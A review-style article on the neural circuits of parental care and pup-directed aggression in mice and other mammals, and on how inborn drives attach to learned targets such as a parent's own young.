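# Neural circuits of parental behavior and how inborn drives find learned targets

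## How can genes aim a drive at something the brain must learn to recognise?

Parental care is the feeding, warming, cleaning, carrying and defending that adult animals do to keep their young alive. Most newborn mammals are helpless and die without it. Rodent parents follow a recognisable routine: they build a nest, carry stray pups back to it, groom them and nurse them. Researchers have spent decades tracing the brain circuits behind this behaviour, mostly in laboratory mice and rats, with important work in sheep and voles. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews the results.

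A drive is an inborn tendency to seek or avoid something, strong enough to outcompete other activities. Caring for young and hunger are both drives, and they compete with each other. The presence of pups can suppress eating in hungry mice, while hunger can make virgin females neglect or attack pups.

Some drives have targets simple enough for genes to specify. A gene can give cells in the nose a receptor for one chemical, and development can connect those cells, through a few relays, to circuits that produce approach or retreat. This is how rats avoid the smell of fox urine even if they have never met a fox. A parent's target is harder to specify. A ewe learns the odour of her own lamb in the hours after birth. For a human parent, "my infant" combines a particular face, voice and smell. No ancestor ever met that infant, so natural selection could not have stored a description of it. The parent's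 brain has to build the pattern from experience, in cells whose role is not fixed before birth.

Such a pattern is a learned concept, which is activity that a brain comes to use, through experience, for a kind of thing or an individual. Any activity that encodes something is called a representation. The puzzle is how an inherited drive gets attached to a learned concept. Adam Marblestone uses shame as an example in an essay for Asterisk. A person who blunders in front of an admired scientist feels ashamed, and the circuits that generate the feeling are largely inborn. But no inborn circuit contains the category "scientist" or specifies which neurons will eventually represent it.

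### The size of the genome

One reason to think genes cannot spell out what the brain must recognise is that the genome is too small to list the brain's wiring. Zador (2019) compares the two in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*. DNA has four letters, so each letter carries at most two bits. The human genome has about three billion letters and so holds at most about six billion bits, a little under one gigabyte. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with at least a thousand synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Listing the wiring would require naming a target neuron for every synapse, and picking one out of 10<sup>11</sup> takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits. For 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, that comes to 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits.

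Zador estimates the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more. Dividing the two numbers gives slightly less, about 600,000. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, puts it at five to six orders for the human cortex alone. The inputs are rough. The usual count of human neurons is 86 billion, but *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the evidence supports only a range from 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters here, because moving across the whole range changes the number of bits needed to name a target by less than one.

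Nobody has counted all the synapses in a mouse brain, so the total has to be estimated. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a survey of progress towards copying brains in software, gives the adult mouse 63 to 70 million neurons in a brain of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. Software detected 523 million synapses in the one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that researchers have densely reconstructed. Scaling that up gives more than 200 billion for the whole brain, but cortex is not representative. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, found high synapse densities in cortex and low ones in the hypothalamus, brainstem and cerebellum. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* provides a safer lower bound by multiplying a measured density by the volume of the neocortex, which gives about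 89 billion synapses in the neocortex alone. A round figure of 100 billion for the whole brain is therefore deliberately low.

In *Complete genome assemblies of two mouse subspecies reveal structural diversity of telomeres*, Francis, Gozashti and colleagues (2025) count 2.64 billion DNA letters in the genome of the standard laboratory mouse, excluding the sex chromosomes.

| | Neurons | Synapses | Bits to list the wiring | Bits in the genome | Result |
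|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | about 7,000 | about 6 × 10<sup>4</sup> | about 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> | the list fits thousands of times over |
| Mouse | 70 million | at least 10<sup>11</sup> | at least 2.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 5.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> | about 500 times too long, or more |
| Human | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | about 600,000 times too long |

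A more efficient code could shorten the list. For example, the order of a neuron's targets carries no information, and leaving it out saves about a third of the bits in the mouse, but that is far from enough. The genome also has less room for the list than the table suggests, because about a third of the mouse's letters belong to repeated sequences scattered through the chromosomes, and its roughly 21,400 protein-coding genes are needed for the liver, the skeleton and the rest of the body as well as the brain.

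So the worm's genome could hold a complete wiring list, and the worm's wiring is much the same from one individual to the next. A mammal's genome could not hold such a list, so it must hold rules for wiring, which can be very short. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which specifies a grid of any size. More useful rules use chemical markers to connect one type of cell to another. Growing fibres find their destinations by the molecules on the surfaces of other cells.

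Complex behavior can be inborn. Zador argues that most animal behavior comes from wiring rules tuned by evolution, and only a small part from learning. Spiders are ready to hunt from the start, and mice respond defensively to a dark shape looming overhead. Related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrow of their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of hatchling turtles, which head for the sea. Shuvaev and colleagues have since trained a small artificial network to generate the connections of a much larger one, which then performed well before any training of its own. These examples are good evidence that a small genome can specify elaborate behavior. Zador's claim about most behavior is stronger, and the arithmetic does not settle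 it either way.

"My infant" is hard for genes to specify because the information about a particular lamb does not exist until the lamb does. Even a mammal with a genome as large as the marbled lungfish's, which is more than 40 times the size of the human one, would have the same problem. Also, a wiring rule that works by chemical markers picks out types of cell, but the cells that come to respond to one lamb's odour need not carry any marker that distinguishes them from their neighbours. They differ in when they fire, which depends on experience.

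Zador's example of inborn and learned parts working together is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that becomes active when an animal is in one particular spot. Rat pups form place cells the first time they explore an open space outside the nest, so the tendency to form them is inborn. But the match between cells and spots is not inborn, and it changes when the animal enters a new environment. A drive to return to one spot therefore could not be connected at birth to the cell for that spot. The brain would need some way to identify the cell later.

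### Where drives and learning meet in the brain

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, body temperature, mating and other functions essential to survival or reproduction. Parental care in rodents depends on the medial preoptic area (MPOA), at the front of the hypothalamus. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls many reflexes and stereotyped movements. Its upper part, the midbrain, includes the superior colliculus, which Marblestone describes as a second, mostly innate visual system that quickly detects motion, faces and threats. Such a circuit is an inborn cue detector, meaning that it forms during development and responds to a simple sensory feature without prior experience of it.

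Such a detector can only respond to a proxy, a simple cue that usually accompanies the thing that matters. A mother mouse's reproductive success depends on her offspring surviving, but the cues that reach her are a smell, a series of ultrasonic cries and warmth against her snout.

Much of an animal's detailed knowledge of the world, including what particular cries or faces mean, takes shape in the cortex, the brain's outer sheet. The striatum, which lies beneath the cortex, helps to select actions and learns which ones bring reward, an outcome that makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever led to it. Neurons in the midbrain supply the striatum with dopamine, a signalling molecule closely tied to reward. Many dopamine neurons signal the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. When an animal gets more than it expected, these neurons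 fire faster, and the connections that were active just before grow stronger. Dopamine here acts as a teaching signal, meaning activity that determines what a learning circuit strengthens. A reflex can also act as a teaching signal if a circuit learns to predict when the reflex is about to occur.

Some learning happens easily only within a limited time, called a sensitive period. Ewes seem to have one for learning their lambs' odour in the first hours after birth. When experimenters numbed the medial amygdala, which relays smell and social signals, during those hours, ewes were later worse at recognising their lambs' odour.

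Marblestone's essay follows Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, in dividing the brain into a learning part (cortex, striatum and some others) and a mostly hardwired steering part (chiefly hypothalamus and brainstem). The division is a useful starting point, but it understates how much the steering circuits for parental behavior can change. Jamieson and Kohl describe parental circuits, including those in the hypothalamus, as highly plastic. Pregnancy hormones and repeated contact with pups both remodel them. "Inborn" therefore means that a circuit works without experience of its target, though the circuit can still change.

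### How experimenters test for causes

The oldest way to find out what a brain region does is to destroy, or lesion, it. Female rats with MPOA lesions stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, though they still move and perceive more or less normally. This is good evidence that something in the region is necessary for care, but it does not identify the cells, because a lesion kills every type of neuron there and may cut fibres that only pass through. Genetic ablation is more selective because researchers alter the animals so that only cells using a chosen gene die.

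Normal behaviour after either procedure proves little, because another route may have taken over. Depriving a mother rodent of one sense has little effect on her response to pups, but disrupting two or more produces severe deficits. Experiments that removed only smell, or only hearing, could have led researchers to conclude that neither mattered.

Researchers can also switch cells on or off. In optogenetics, they put a light-sensitive protein in the chosen cells and shine light on them through a thin fibre, changing the cells' activity within a fraction of a second. In chemogenetics, they use an engineered receptor and a drug that acts on it, and the effects are slower and last longer. Silencing cells shows whether the behavior needs them at that moment, and activating them shows whether their firing is enough to trigger it. It is easy to read too much into activation results, because artificial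 stimulation may drive cells in ways that never occur naturally. In male mice, weak stimulation of one group of neurons in the medial amygdala promotes grooming of pups, but stronger stimulation of the same neurons can trigger killing.

Researchers can record neurons without manipulating their activity by giving them a protein that glows when calcium rises inside a firing neuron, then measuring the light. This method can follow up to about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, but it is too slow to catch every impulse. A recording can rule out a supposed cause that occurs after its effect, but otherwise it shows only correlations. For example, neurons that are active while a mouse carries a pup might be causing the carrying or responding to the pup in its mouth.

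Gene knockout removes a gene, often from every cell and from conception onwards, and so tests whether an animal needs the molecule the gene encodes. Here too the brain has time to compensate. Oxytocin is a hormone and brain signalling molecule released during birth and nursing. Mice that lack it or its receptor take longer to begin caring for pups, but once care is established their deficits are surprisingly subtle. Drugs that block oxytocin in adult rats and sheep also delay the start of maternal behavior. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

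To show that a signal teaches, rather than just accompanies good performance, experimenters have to interfere with it during learning and test the animal later. One group inhibited dopamine neurons in virgin female mice only while the mice were in contact with pups, and found that they were worse at retrieving pups later.

### Why parenting is a good test

In *Parenting*, Kohl (2020) proposed parental behavior as a model for studying how circuits produce behavior, partly because researchers had already identified several of the cell types involved and found largely similar circuits in males and females. Parental behavior also suits the narrower question of how a drive reaches a learned target. It is vital, so selection on it must be strong. It is also easy to measure. In pup retrieval, the standard laboratory test, an observer times how long a mouse takes to carry a displaced pup back to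 the nest. Mice also allow natural comparisons between virgin females, mothers, males that attack pups and fathers that tend them.

Some parental behavior needs no practice. Jamieson and Kohl report recent work in which young mice began to care for pups abruptly between their 14th and 15th days of life, regardless of earlier social experience. But the young an animal cares for are new each time. Species differ in how specific the target of care must be, which affects what an experiment can show. Virgin mice often tend other mice's pups, so much of the mouse evidence concerns pups as a category. The ewe's attachment to one lamb is a stricter test of how an inborn drive finds a learned target.

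Four questions separate the parts of the problem in any species.

1. Which cue is inborn? The best evidence is a response at the first encounter, in an animal that has had no chance to learn it. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces, for example, still prefer faces when they first meet them.
2. What does the animal learn? If experience supplies the target, then animals with different experience should end up responding to different things, as people do to the particular faces they know.
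3. What links the two? There has to be some route by which an inborn response marks out the right learned pattern from all the others active in the brain, and interrupting a candidate teaching signal during learning should leave the later behavior weaker or misdirected.
4. How does the link fail? A drive that finds its target through a proxy can attach to the wrong thing when the proxy turns up without it, or fail to attach at all when the proxy is missing or comes too late.

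## The hypothalamic cells that make mice care for pups or attack them

Virgin rats find strange pups aversive, but in 1967 Jay Rosenblatt reported that continuous exposure to pups was enough to make them start caring for them. Jamieson and Kohl recount that this also happens in females without ovaries or a pituitary gland, so it does not depend on the hormones those organs release. Hormones can also induce care. In 1968 Terkel and Rosenblatt injected virgin rats with blood plasma from mothers, and the virgins began to behave maternally. The virgin brain evidently already contained most of the machinery for care.

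Michael Numan's lesion experiments, published in 1974, suggested that maternal behaviour depends on the MPOA. Numan and colleagues later used toxins that kill nerve cells but spare passing fibres. The mothers still largely stopped retrieving and nursing their pups, which lost a great deal of weight, according to *Wired for motherhood*, an article on care and aggression in virgin mice. Other experimenters put oestradiol or prolactin directly into the MPOA and got maternal-like responses from virgin females and even males. But the MPOA contains many kinds of neuron and also takes part in mating and temperature control, so these experiments did not identify the cells responsible.

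### Galanin neurons

*Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) starts from the observation that virgin male laboratory mice usually attack pups, while virgin females usually care for them without training. Males stop attacking around the time their own pups are due.

The researchers first disabled the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose that detects chemicals on contact, by knocking out the gene for an ion channel its neurons need. They put four newborn pups in the corner of each mouse's cage farthest from the nest. The pups were unrelated to the mouse and had never met an adult male, so they carried no male scent. The 11 virgin males without the channel attacked the pups far less than 17 males with one working copy of the gene. Many of them built nests and retrieved, groomed and crouched over the pups, though they did less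 of this than females with the same mutation.

Virgin male mice already have a working circuit for care, but vomeronasal signals from pups normally suppress it. The mutants lacked the channel from conception, so their behavior might instead reflect altered development of the preoptic area, which vomeronasal input helps to shape. However, surgically removing the vomeronasal organ also stops virgin males from attacking pups and brings out care.

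To see which cells are active in parenting, Wu and colleagues looked for *c-fos*, a gene that neurons switch on after a burst of activity. Many MPOA cells had switched it on in virgin females, fathers and mutant males that had cared for pups, but few had in virgin males that had attacked them. Mating also activated the MPOA. The researchers could distinguish the cells active in mating from those active in parenting because *c-fos* RNA appears first in a cell's nucleus and later in its cytoplasm. They gave males two five-minute encounters half an hour apart and compared the two signals. About 70% of the cells overlapped when both encounters involved the same behaviour, but only 20 to 30% did when one was mating and the other parenting.

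Of all the molecular markers tested, galanin best matched the MPOA cells active during parenting. It was present in 38% of these cells in virgin females, 44% in mothers and 33% in fathers. The match is still imprecise, since more than half of the cells active in parenting had no galanin, and roughly three quarters of the galanin cells showed no sign of activity.

The researchers then used a virus to make galanin cells in the MPOA produce diphtheria toxin, which killed about 60% of them on average.

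- **Virgin females** that lost more than half of these cells retrieved, crouched and built nests less than controls, and many attacked pups. Their grooming also fell, but not by a statistically clear amount.
- **Mothers** with similar losses mostly failed to retrieve, while control mothers retrieved all four pups.
- **Fathers** were also badly affected. Only 2 of 14 with large losses behaved parentally, against 9 of 12 controls.

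The mice moved normally, and males fought other males as usual but mounted females less. Killing about 70% of a different MPOA cell type, marked by an enzyme used to make dopamine, had no effect on parenting. This is strong evidence that care depends on galanin cells in particular and that damage to the area alone does not explain the result. However, the number of surviving galanin cells only weakly predicted how a given female behaved. Across 23 virgin females, its correlation with time spent on care was 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

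Mothers and fathers that lost their galanin cells neglected pups but did not attack them. The cells therefore seem to restrain attack in virgin females, while something else restrains it in parents.

In the reverse experiment, Wu and colleagues chose males that attacked pups and made their galanin neurons sensitive to light. They switched the light on whenever a male touched a pup with its snout. Six males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light on and in 18 of 19 trials without it. With the light on, they also groomed the pups at length. Activating the central MPOA likewise reduced pup killing by virgin males (Tsuneoka, 2015).

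However, activating the cells triggered only grooming, not retrieval or nest building, which was odd because killing them impaired nearly every part of parental care. Stimulated fathers groomed their pups more but crouched over them less. The males also moved around more and fought other males less.

### Separate pools for separate parts of care

The same Harvard laboratory then traced the cells' connections. In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) used a modified rabies virus that crosses one synapse backwards, from a galanin neuron to the cells that signal to it. They found inputs from more than 20 areas. About a fifth came from within the MPOA, and the second-largest share came from the arcuate nucleus, which helps control feeding. Others came from areas involved in reward, emotion and the processing of vomeronasal signals.

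The inputs active during parenting differed between groups of mice. Cells in the vomeronasal pathway were active in fathers and in virgin females that cared for pups, but not in mothers. The researchers suggest that only motherhood silences this pathway completely.

Galanin neurons send fibres to about 20 areas. Researchers injected tracers of different colours into pairs of these areas and found that few galanin neurons picked up both, so the neurons form largely separate pools that each project to a different area. The pools receive input from similar sources, but in different proportions.

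The researchers studied three pools closely. One projects to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps produce instinctive movements. Another projects to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the dopamine neurons involved in reward. The third projects to the medial amygdala. The researchers recorded each pool's activity with a calcium-sensitive protein, then used light to activate or silence its fibres at their destination. To measure how hard a mouse would work to reach pups, they placed a climbable barrier between them.

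| Pool's target | When the pool was active | Effect of activating it | Effect of silencing it in virgin females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey | Grooming pups | More grooming in both sexes, fewer attacks by virgin males, no change in barrier crossing | Less grooming |
| Ventral tegmental area | No clear change on average; weak activity on entering the nest in 4 of 12 mice | More barrier crossing in both sexes, no change in how mice treated pups | Less barrier crossing |
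| Medial amygdala | Most kinds of parental behaviour | Less fighting between males, less sniffing of male intruders by females, little change towards pups | No effect on contact with an intruder |

The evidence is strongest for the grooming pool, because the recordings and both manipulations agree. This pool also helps explain why the 2014 stimulation produced mostly grooming. About 90% of galanin neurons are inhibitory, and those that reach the periaqueductal grey connect to other inhibitory neurons there. They probably trigger grooming by inhibiting neurons that suppress it. In line with this, a drug that blocks inhibition in the periaqueductal grey makes animals lick and groom pups more.

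The pool of neurons that projects to the ventral tegmental area affected how hard mice worked to reach pups. But when this pool was stimulated, virgin males that climbed a barrier to reach pups still attacked them, so working harder to reach a pup is not the same as being driven to care for it. Kohl and colleagues argue that this pool is normally active only during parental interactions, so its effect serves care, but they recorded little activity in it.

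The evidence for the medial amygdala pool's role comes mainly from activating it. Silencing it did not change contact with adults, perhaps because the pool is already barely active in virgin females. If the activation result holds up, this pool keeps a parent from being distracted by other adults.

### Cells that promote attack and neglect

In 2020 Kohl concluded that mice attack pups both because their care circuit is inactive and because attack has a circuit of its own. Later experiments support this conclusion.

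*Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* (Autry, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that cells in the perifornical area, a small part of the hypothalamus, become active when virgin males attack pups. Just over half of these active cells contained urocortin-3, a signalling molecule. The urocortin-3 cells did not become active when mice fought other adults, hunted, ate or were stressed, or when mothers defended their young.

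The team used light to silence these cells in eight virgin males and compared the mice with six controls. Fewer of the males with silenced cells attacked, and those that did took longer to start. Attacks were even rarer in a later session without the light, which suggests that silencing the cells had changed something downstream. The males did not begin to care for the pups, but each test lasted only five minutes, and males typically take four to seven minutes to retrieve a pup.

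Activating the cells in virgin females mostly produced neglect. With a drug that kept the cells active for longer, females retrieved 18% of pups, against 70% for controls, and only a few showed aggression. The results depended on where the researchers stimulated the cells' fibres:

- In the ventromedial hypothalamus, stimulation shortened the time females spent investigating a pup and reduced retrieval, without aggression.
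- In the lateral septum, which is involved in anxiety, it reduced grooming. About a third of females handled pups roughly or bit them, and 2 of 10 tried to escape.
- In the amygdalohippocampal area, it made just over half of the females bite pups or carry them around roughly without bringing them to the nest.

Unlike galanin neurons, many urocortin-3 neurons branch to more than one of these areas. An impulse can travel back along a stimulated fibre and out along the neuron's other branches, so the three effects may not be as separate as they look. Even so, stimulating different sites produced clearly different behaviour.

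A second set of attack cells, which carry an oestrogen receptor, lies in the principal nucleus of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region connected with both the amygdala and the hypothalamus. Mei, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice*, started from the fact that wild female mice with no young of their own often kill pups. People have bred laboratory strains to be much gentler.

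The team stimulated each of seven areas connected to the MPOA to see whether it caused attacks. According to NYU Langone Health, where the researchers work, blocking the principal nucleus prevented pup killing almost every time. Activating it made females, even mothers, kill pups in nearly all trials, and they attacked within a second. The mice rarely attacked adults. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis*, a review of these cells, reports that mothers went back to normal care once the light went off. It also reports that silencing cells of this type reduces mating and fighting in males, so they affect more than pup killing.

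This is the strongest evidence for a dedicated attack circuit because these attacks were fast and consistent. Autry and colleagues made only pilot attempts to activate urocortin-3 cells in mothers, and they saw no effect.

### How care and attack suppress each other

Cells in the principal nucleus and oestrogen-sensitive cells in the MPOA inhibit each other. Mei and colleagues showed this in brain slices by activating one region while recording from the other. About 80% of galanin neurons carry the same oestrogen receptor as these MPOA cells, so the two groups overlap heavily.

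When two groups of neurons inhibit each other, a small difference in their activity tends to grow, because the more active group inhibits the other and so receives less inhibition itself. This helps explain why a mouse usually either attacks a pup or cares for it. It also means a modest change in hormones could switch the animal from one behaviour to the other. In females without young, the attack cells are highly active and inhibit the MPOA. After birth, the MPOA becomes more active and probably suppresses the attack cells.

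The MPOA is the second-largest source of input to the urocortin-3 cells, and about half of the MPOA cells that signal to them contain galanin. Since galanin neurons are mostly inhibitory, they probably keep the urocortin-3 cells quiet while a mouse cares for pups, which may be why activating the urocortin-3 cells in females produced so little outright aggression. The urocortin-3 cells may in turn influence the MPOA through the amygdalohippocampal area, which they excite. That area sends fibres to the MPOA, and activating those fibres makes males attack pups.

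Signals from elsewhere in the brain can also affect how mice treat pups. In *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues found that serotonin neurons projecting to the MPOA promote care in mothers, while others projecting to the bed nucleus suppress contact with pups in virgin females.

### What pregnancy changes

A female mouse's care for pups increases during pregnancy, and by late pregnancy it matches a mother's. Progesterone and oestradiol, the main ovarian hormones, both rise sharply at this stage, and the order in which they act matters. In rats without ovaries, 4 to 10 days of progesterone lower the dose of oestradiol later needed to induce care. In mice, oestradiol induces care within hours when given just after progesterone is withdrawn, but prolonged exposure to oestradiol impairs pup retrieval and nest building.

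Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) showed in *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* that oestradiol makes galanin neurons fire less at rest but respond more readily when excited. Progesterone makes them grow more dendritic spines, the small projections where neurons receive signals, and gain new excitatory connections. Together, these changes make the neurons respond more strongly and selectively to pups. The changes from progesterone appear to be permanent.

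The researchers also deleted the receptor for one hormone or the other from the galanin neurons alone. With either receptor missing, pregnancy no longer increased parental behaviour, and the females remained poor at caring for pups afterwards. Neither hormone can therefore fully replace the other, and because only these cells had lost a receptor, both hormones must act on them directly.

Removing the oestrogen receptor from the whole MPOA has broader effects. Females retrieve, nurse and groom less, and some kill pups. *Reproductive function and behaviors*, a review of oestrogen receptors in the brain, reports that reducing the receptor there does not affect mothers' attacks on intruders. It also describes experiments in which silencing the oestrogen-sensitive cells at particular moments showed that females needed them to make contact with a pup and to finish carrying it home. Silencing the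 cells after a female had settled over her pups made no difference. This fits the recordings by Kohl and colleagues, in which galanin neurons were active during sniffing, grooming and retrieval but not during crouching.

When researchers deleted the prolactin receptor from the MPOA, mothers stopped caring for their pups but still produced milk. Nursing hormones also act outside the MPOA. In *Maternal aggression driven by the transient mobilisation of a dormant hormone-sensitive circuit*, Stagkourakis, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied neurons near the back of the hypothalamus that are normally quiet in females. Prolactin and oxytocin make these neurons excitable during nursing, and mothers then attack intruders, sometimes interrupting pup care to do so.

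Hormones also affect whether hunger disrupts care. Neuroscience News' *Hungry Brain Rewrites Emotional Priorities* describes a Francis Crick Institute study in which food-deprived virgin females became aggressive towards pups only at certain points in their reproductive cycle. Hunger-promoting neurons in the arcuate nucleus inhibit MPOA cells, and the balance of oestradiol and progesterone determines how strongly those cells respond. Virgin females that have already spent time with pups do not become aggressive when hungry, so experience can protect care from hunger without the hormones of pregnancy.

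### Does the circuit contain a concept of "pup"?

Mice find pups at a distance by smell and by the pups' ultrasonic cries, and up close they use touch and chemicals that the vomeronasal organ detects. Chemicals in pup saliva and the feel of features such as limbs both contribute to male attacks. Female rats retrieved pups less when experimenters numbed the area around the rats' mouths. Some neurons that carry touch signals from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, connect directly to galanin neurons.

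Several findings suggest that the basic response is inborn. Mice abruptly start caring for pups at two weeks old, whatever their social experience. Jamieson and Kohl report that galanin neurons begin responding to pups at the same age, as immune cells in the brain prune the neurons' connections. We would expect an inborn cue detector to develop this way. Virgin females also often care for pups the first time they meet them as adults, but this is weak evidence because laboratory mice grow up among littermates.

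The same inborn cue can lead to opposite behaviour. Vomeronasal signals from pups drive virgin males to attack them, but virgin females with a working vomeronasal organ usually care for pups. Removing vomeronasal sensing was enough to make the males care for pups, although nobody had taught them anything about pups.

It is harder to say whether these cells represent pups in a more general way. Their activity is fairly specific to pups, and contact with adults barely affects it. There are also signs that the circuit combines cues, since in mothers the odour and cries of pups together activate more cells in the MPOA and the bed nucleus than either does alone. But a set of simple detectors feeding into the same cells could produce all of these results. If the cells represented a concept of "pup", they should also respond to anything the animal has learned to treat as a sign of a pup, including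 a cry without a smell.

One branch of the circuit, the galanin neurons that project to the perifornical area, responds to live pups and pup odour but not to recorded pup cries or pup-shaped objects. Other branches might respond differently. Pup cries affect oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus, and a separate pathway from the bed nucleus responds to distress calls.

The calcium recordings by Kohl and colleagues combined light from many neurons, and *c-fos* shows only which cells were active over several minutes. Neither method could detect a pattern across individual cells that represented pups in general, let alone one particular pup. The behavioural tests did not require such a pattern, because the experimenters usually gave mice unfamiliar pups, and the mice still cared for them or attacked them.

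Jamieson and Kohl now suggest that galanin neurons mainly represent an emotional state that makes caring actions more likely. On this view, much of pup recognition happens elsewhere, and the galanin neurons receive the result. Jamieson and Kohl add that researchers still know little about how the circuit encodes signals from pups.

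## How mating turns male mice from attackers into fathers

Mating normally activates a virgin male's dormant care circuit, but only after a long delay. Frederick vom Saal and colleagues worked out the timing in house mice during the 1980s, and *Time and Sex in the Male Mouse* (Perrigo, Belvin and vom Saal, 1992) describes the full sequence. A male often keeps killing pups for many days after he mates. He stops before or around the time his own litter would be born, 18 to 20 days after mating, and cares for pups instead. He spontaneously starts killing pups again 50 to 60 days after mating.

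*Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons* reports that about 39% of virgin male C57BL/6 mice, a common laboratory strain, attacked pups and 56% ignored them. The researchers then housed males with females until three days after the females gave birth, removed the mothers and litters, and six hours later gave each father three unfamiliar, unrelated pups. Every father retrieved pups and none attacked. The fathers had mated, lived with a pregnant female and met their own litter, so this comparison cannot show which experience changed them.

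### Ejaculation starts a timer

Earlier experiments separated these experiences. In a laboratory stock called CF-1, males went through the full cycle of killing, caring and killing again after a single mating, even with no social contact afterwards and no change in hormones from the pituitary or testes. Ejaculation is therefore enough to start the change in these mice. Perrigo, Belvin and Vom Saal (1991), in *Individual variation in the neural timing of infanticide and parental behavior*, reported that living with a female without mating did not stop CF-1 males from killing. The birth of pups in a male's own cage did stop him, even if he had not mated.

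To find out how males keep time, Perrigo and colleagues kept some on 22-hour cycles of light and dark and others on 27-hour cycles. The switch to care depended on the number of cycles since mating, not the number of hours. A male that needed 18 cycles, for example, would switch after 16.5 days on the short schedule and after just over 20 days on the long one. Males switched earlier in constant light and later in constant darkness, but even in darkness they switched within three weeks, so the timer can run without light cues.

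The timer is not very precise, and most males alternate between killing and caring for several days before they settle. Each male has his own typical delay, which was about the same when he mated at six and nine months old but far longer at 18 months. The differences in delay between males correlate with their exposure to sex hormones shortly before birth.

Other researchers put more weight on the female. Elwood and Stolzenberg (2020), in *Flipping the parental switch*, conclude that male mammals typically need to ejaculate and then live with the pregnant female to become parental, although nobody has identified what she contributes. The CF-1 results are hard to dismiss because those males had no female to respond to. The findings probably conflict because species and strains differ in how much they rely on each cue.

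Nobody knows what the timer consists of. One clue is that males have a surge of prolactin when they mate and later grow new neurons, but *Mating-induced prolactin surge is not required for subsequent neurogenesis in male mice* found that these neurons do not depend on the surge. The paper also notes that such a slow change in behaviour suggests slow, lasting changes in the brain.

### Why timing can replace recognition

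Killing another male's pups can benefit a male by removing pups that would compete with his own and by making the mother ready to mate again sooner. For more than two weeks after a mating, no newborn he meets can have come from it, so he can keep killing without risking that litter. Once the litter is due, any newborn might be his, and killing his own offspring would reduce his reproductive success far more than sparing a stranger's. Mouse pups wean at about three weeks, roughly 40 days after the mating, so killing returns only after his young have stopped depending on the nest.

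The time since ejaculation is thus a proxy for paternity. It works as long as most of the newborns a male meets in those weeks are his, which is likely if he stays near the females he has mated with. He needs to detect that something is a pup, but not whose it is. Elwood and Stolzenberg likewise conclude that, in male mammals generally, the male's own state changes and he does not have to recognise the young, the mother or the place where he mated.

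A male relying on this proxy will spare other males' pups whenever he meets them during his caring period. The C57BL/6 fathers even carried unrelated pups to the nest. He will also help raise a litter that another male fathered with his mate. The Conversation's *Who's your daddy?* describes mating with several males as a way for female mice to protect their young, because the males cannot tell which pups are theirs.

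If the timer runs late, a male makes the opposite mistake and kills his own pups. An old male might still be killing when his litter arrives. So might a male kept on artificially long days, because his timer counts day-night cycles and his mate's pregnancy need not lengthen to match. We would also expect a male to kill his own pups if experimenters had used his sperm to inseminate a female he had never met, because he would not have done the mating that starts the timer.

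Some male mice do seem to recognise their young. *Pairmate-dependent pup retrieval as parental behavior in male mice* studied fathers of the ICR strain, which retrieve pups in response to signals from their mate. These fathers retrieve only their biological pups, according to the editorial *Reproductive Neuroendocrinology and Social Behavior*, and males of two other strains, including C57BL/6, do not retrieve pups in response to their mate. So a male mouse can learn or detect more about his pups than the timer requires, but fathers of other strains give good care without this.

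### What changes in a father's brain

Part of the change occurs as early as the nose. *Behavioral transition from attack to parenting in male mice* reports that contact with pups activated vomeronasal sensory neurons in virgin males but not in fathers, and that later stages of the pathway also responded more weakly in fathers. This seems to conflict with Kohl and colleagues' finding that cells in the vomeronasal pathway are active in fathers. Both could be right, because the medial amygdala, one stage of that pathway, also receives signals from the ordinary sense of smell.

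Oxytocin neurons in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus also change when males become fathers. *Plasticity of neural connections underlying oxytocin-mediated parental behaviors of male mice* (Inada et al., 2022) reports that fathers needed oxytocin from this nucleus to care normally for pups. Tracing with a rabies virus showed that the neurons receive stronger excitatory input from the lateral hypothalamus in fathers than in virgin males. Activating the neurons made virgin males less aggressive towards pups and more caring. Oxytocin accounted for only part of this effect, so the neurons must also act through other molecules. Oxytocin also matters less in some rodents than in others, since prairie voles born without its receptor still care for their young.

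Oxytocin neurons can also restrain attack by acting on cells in the amygdalohippocampal area that inhibit the attack-promoting neurons there, according to *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*. Artificially activating those attack-promoting neurons increases pup killing even in fathers. Fatherhood therefore suppresses the attack circuit without dismantling it, which is consistent with killing returning a few weeks later.

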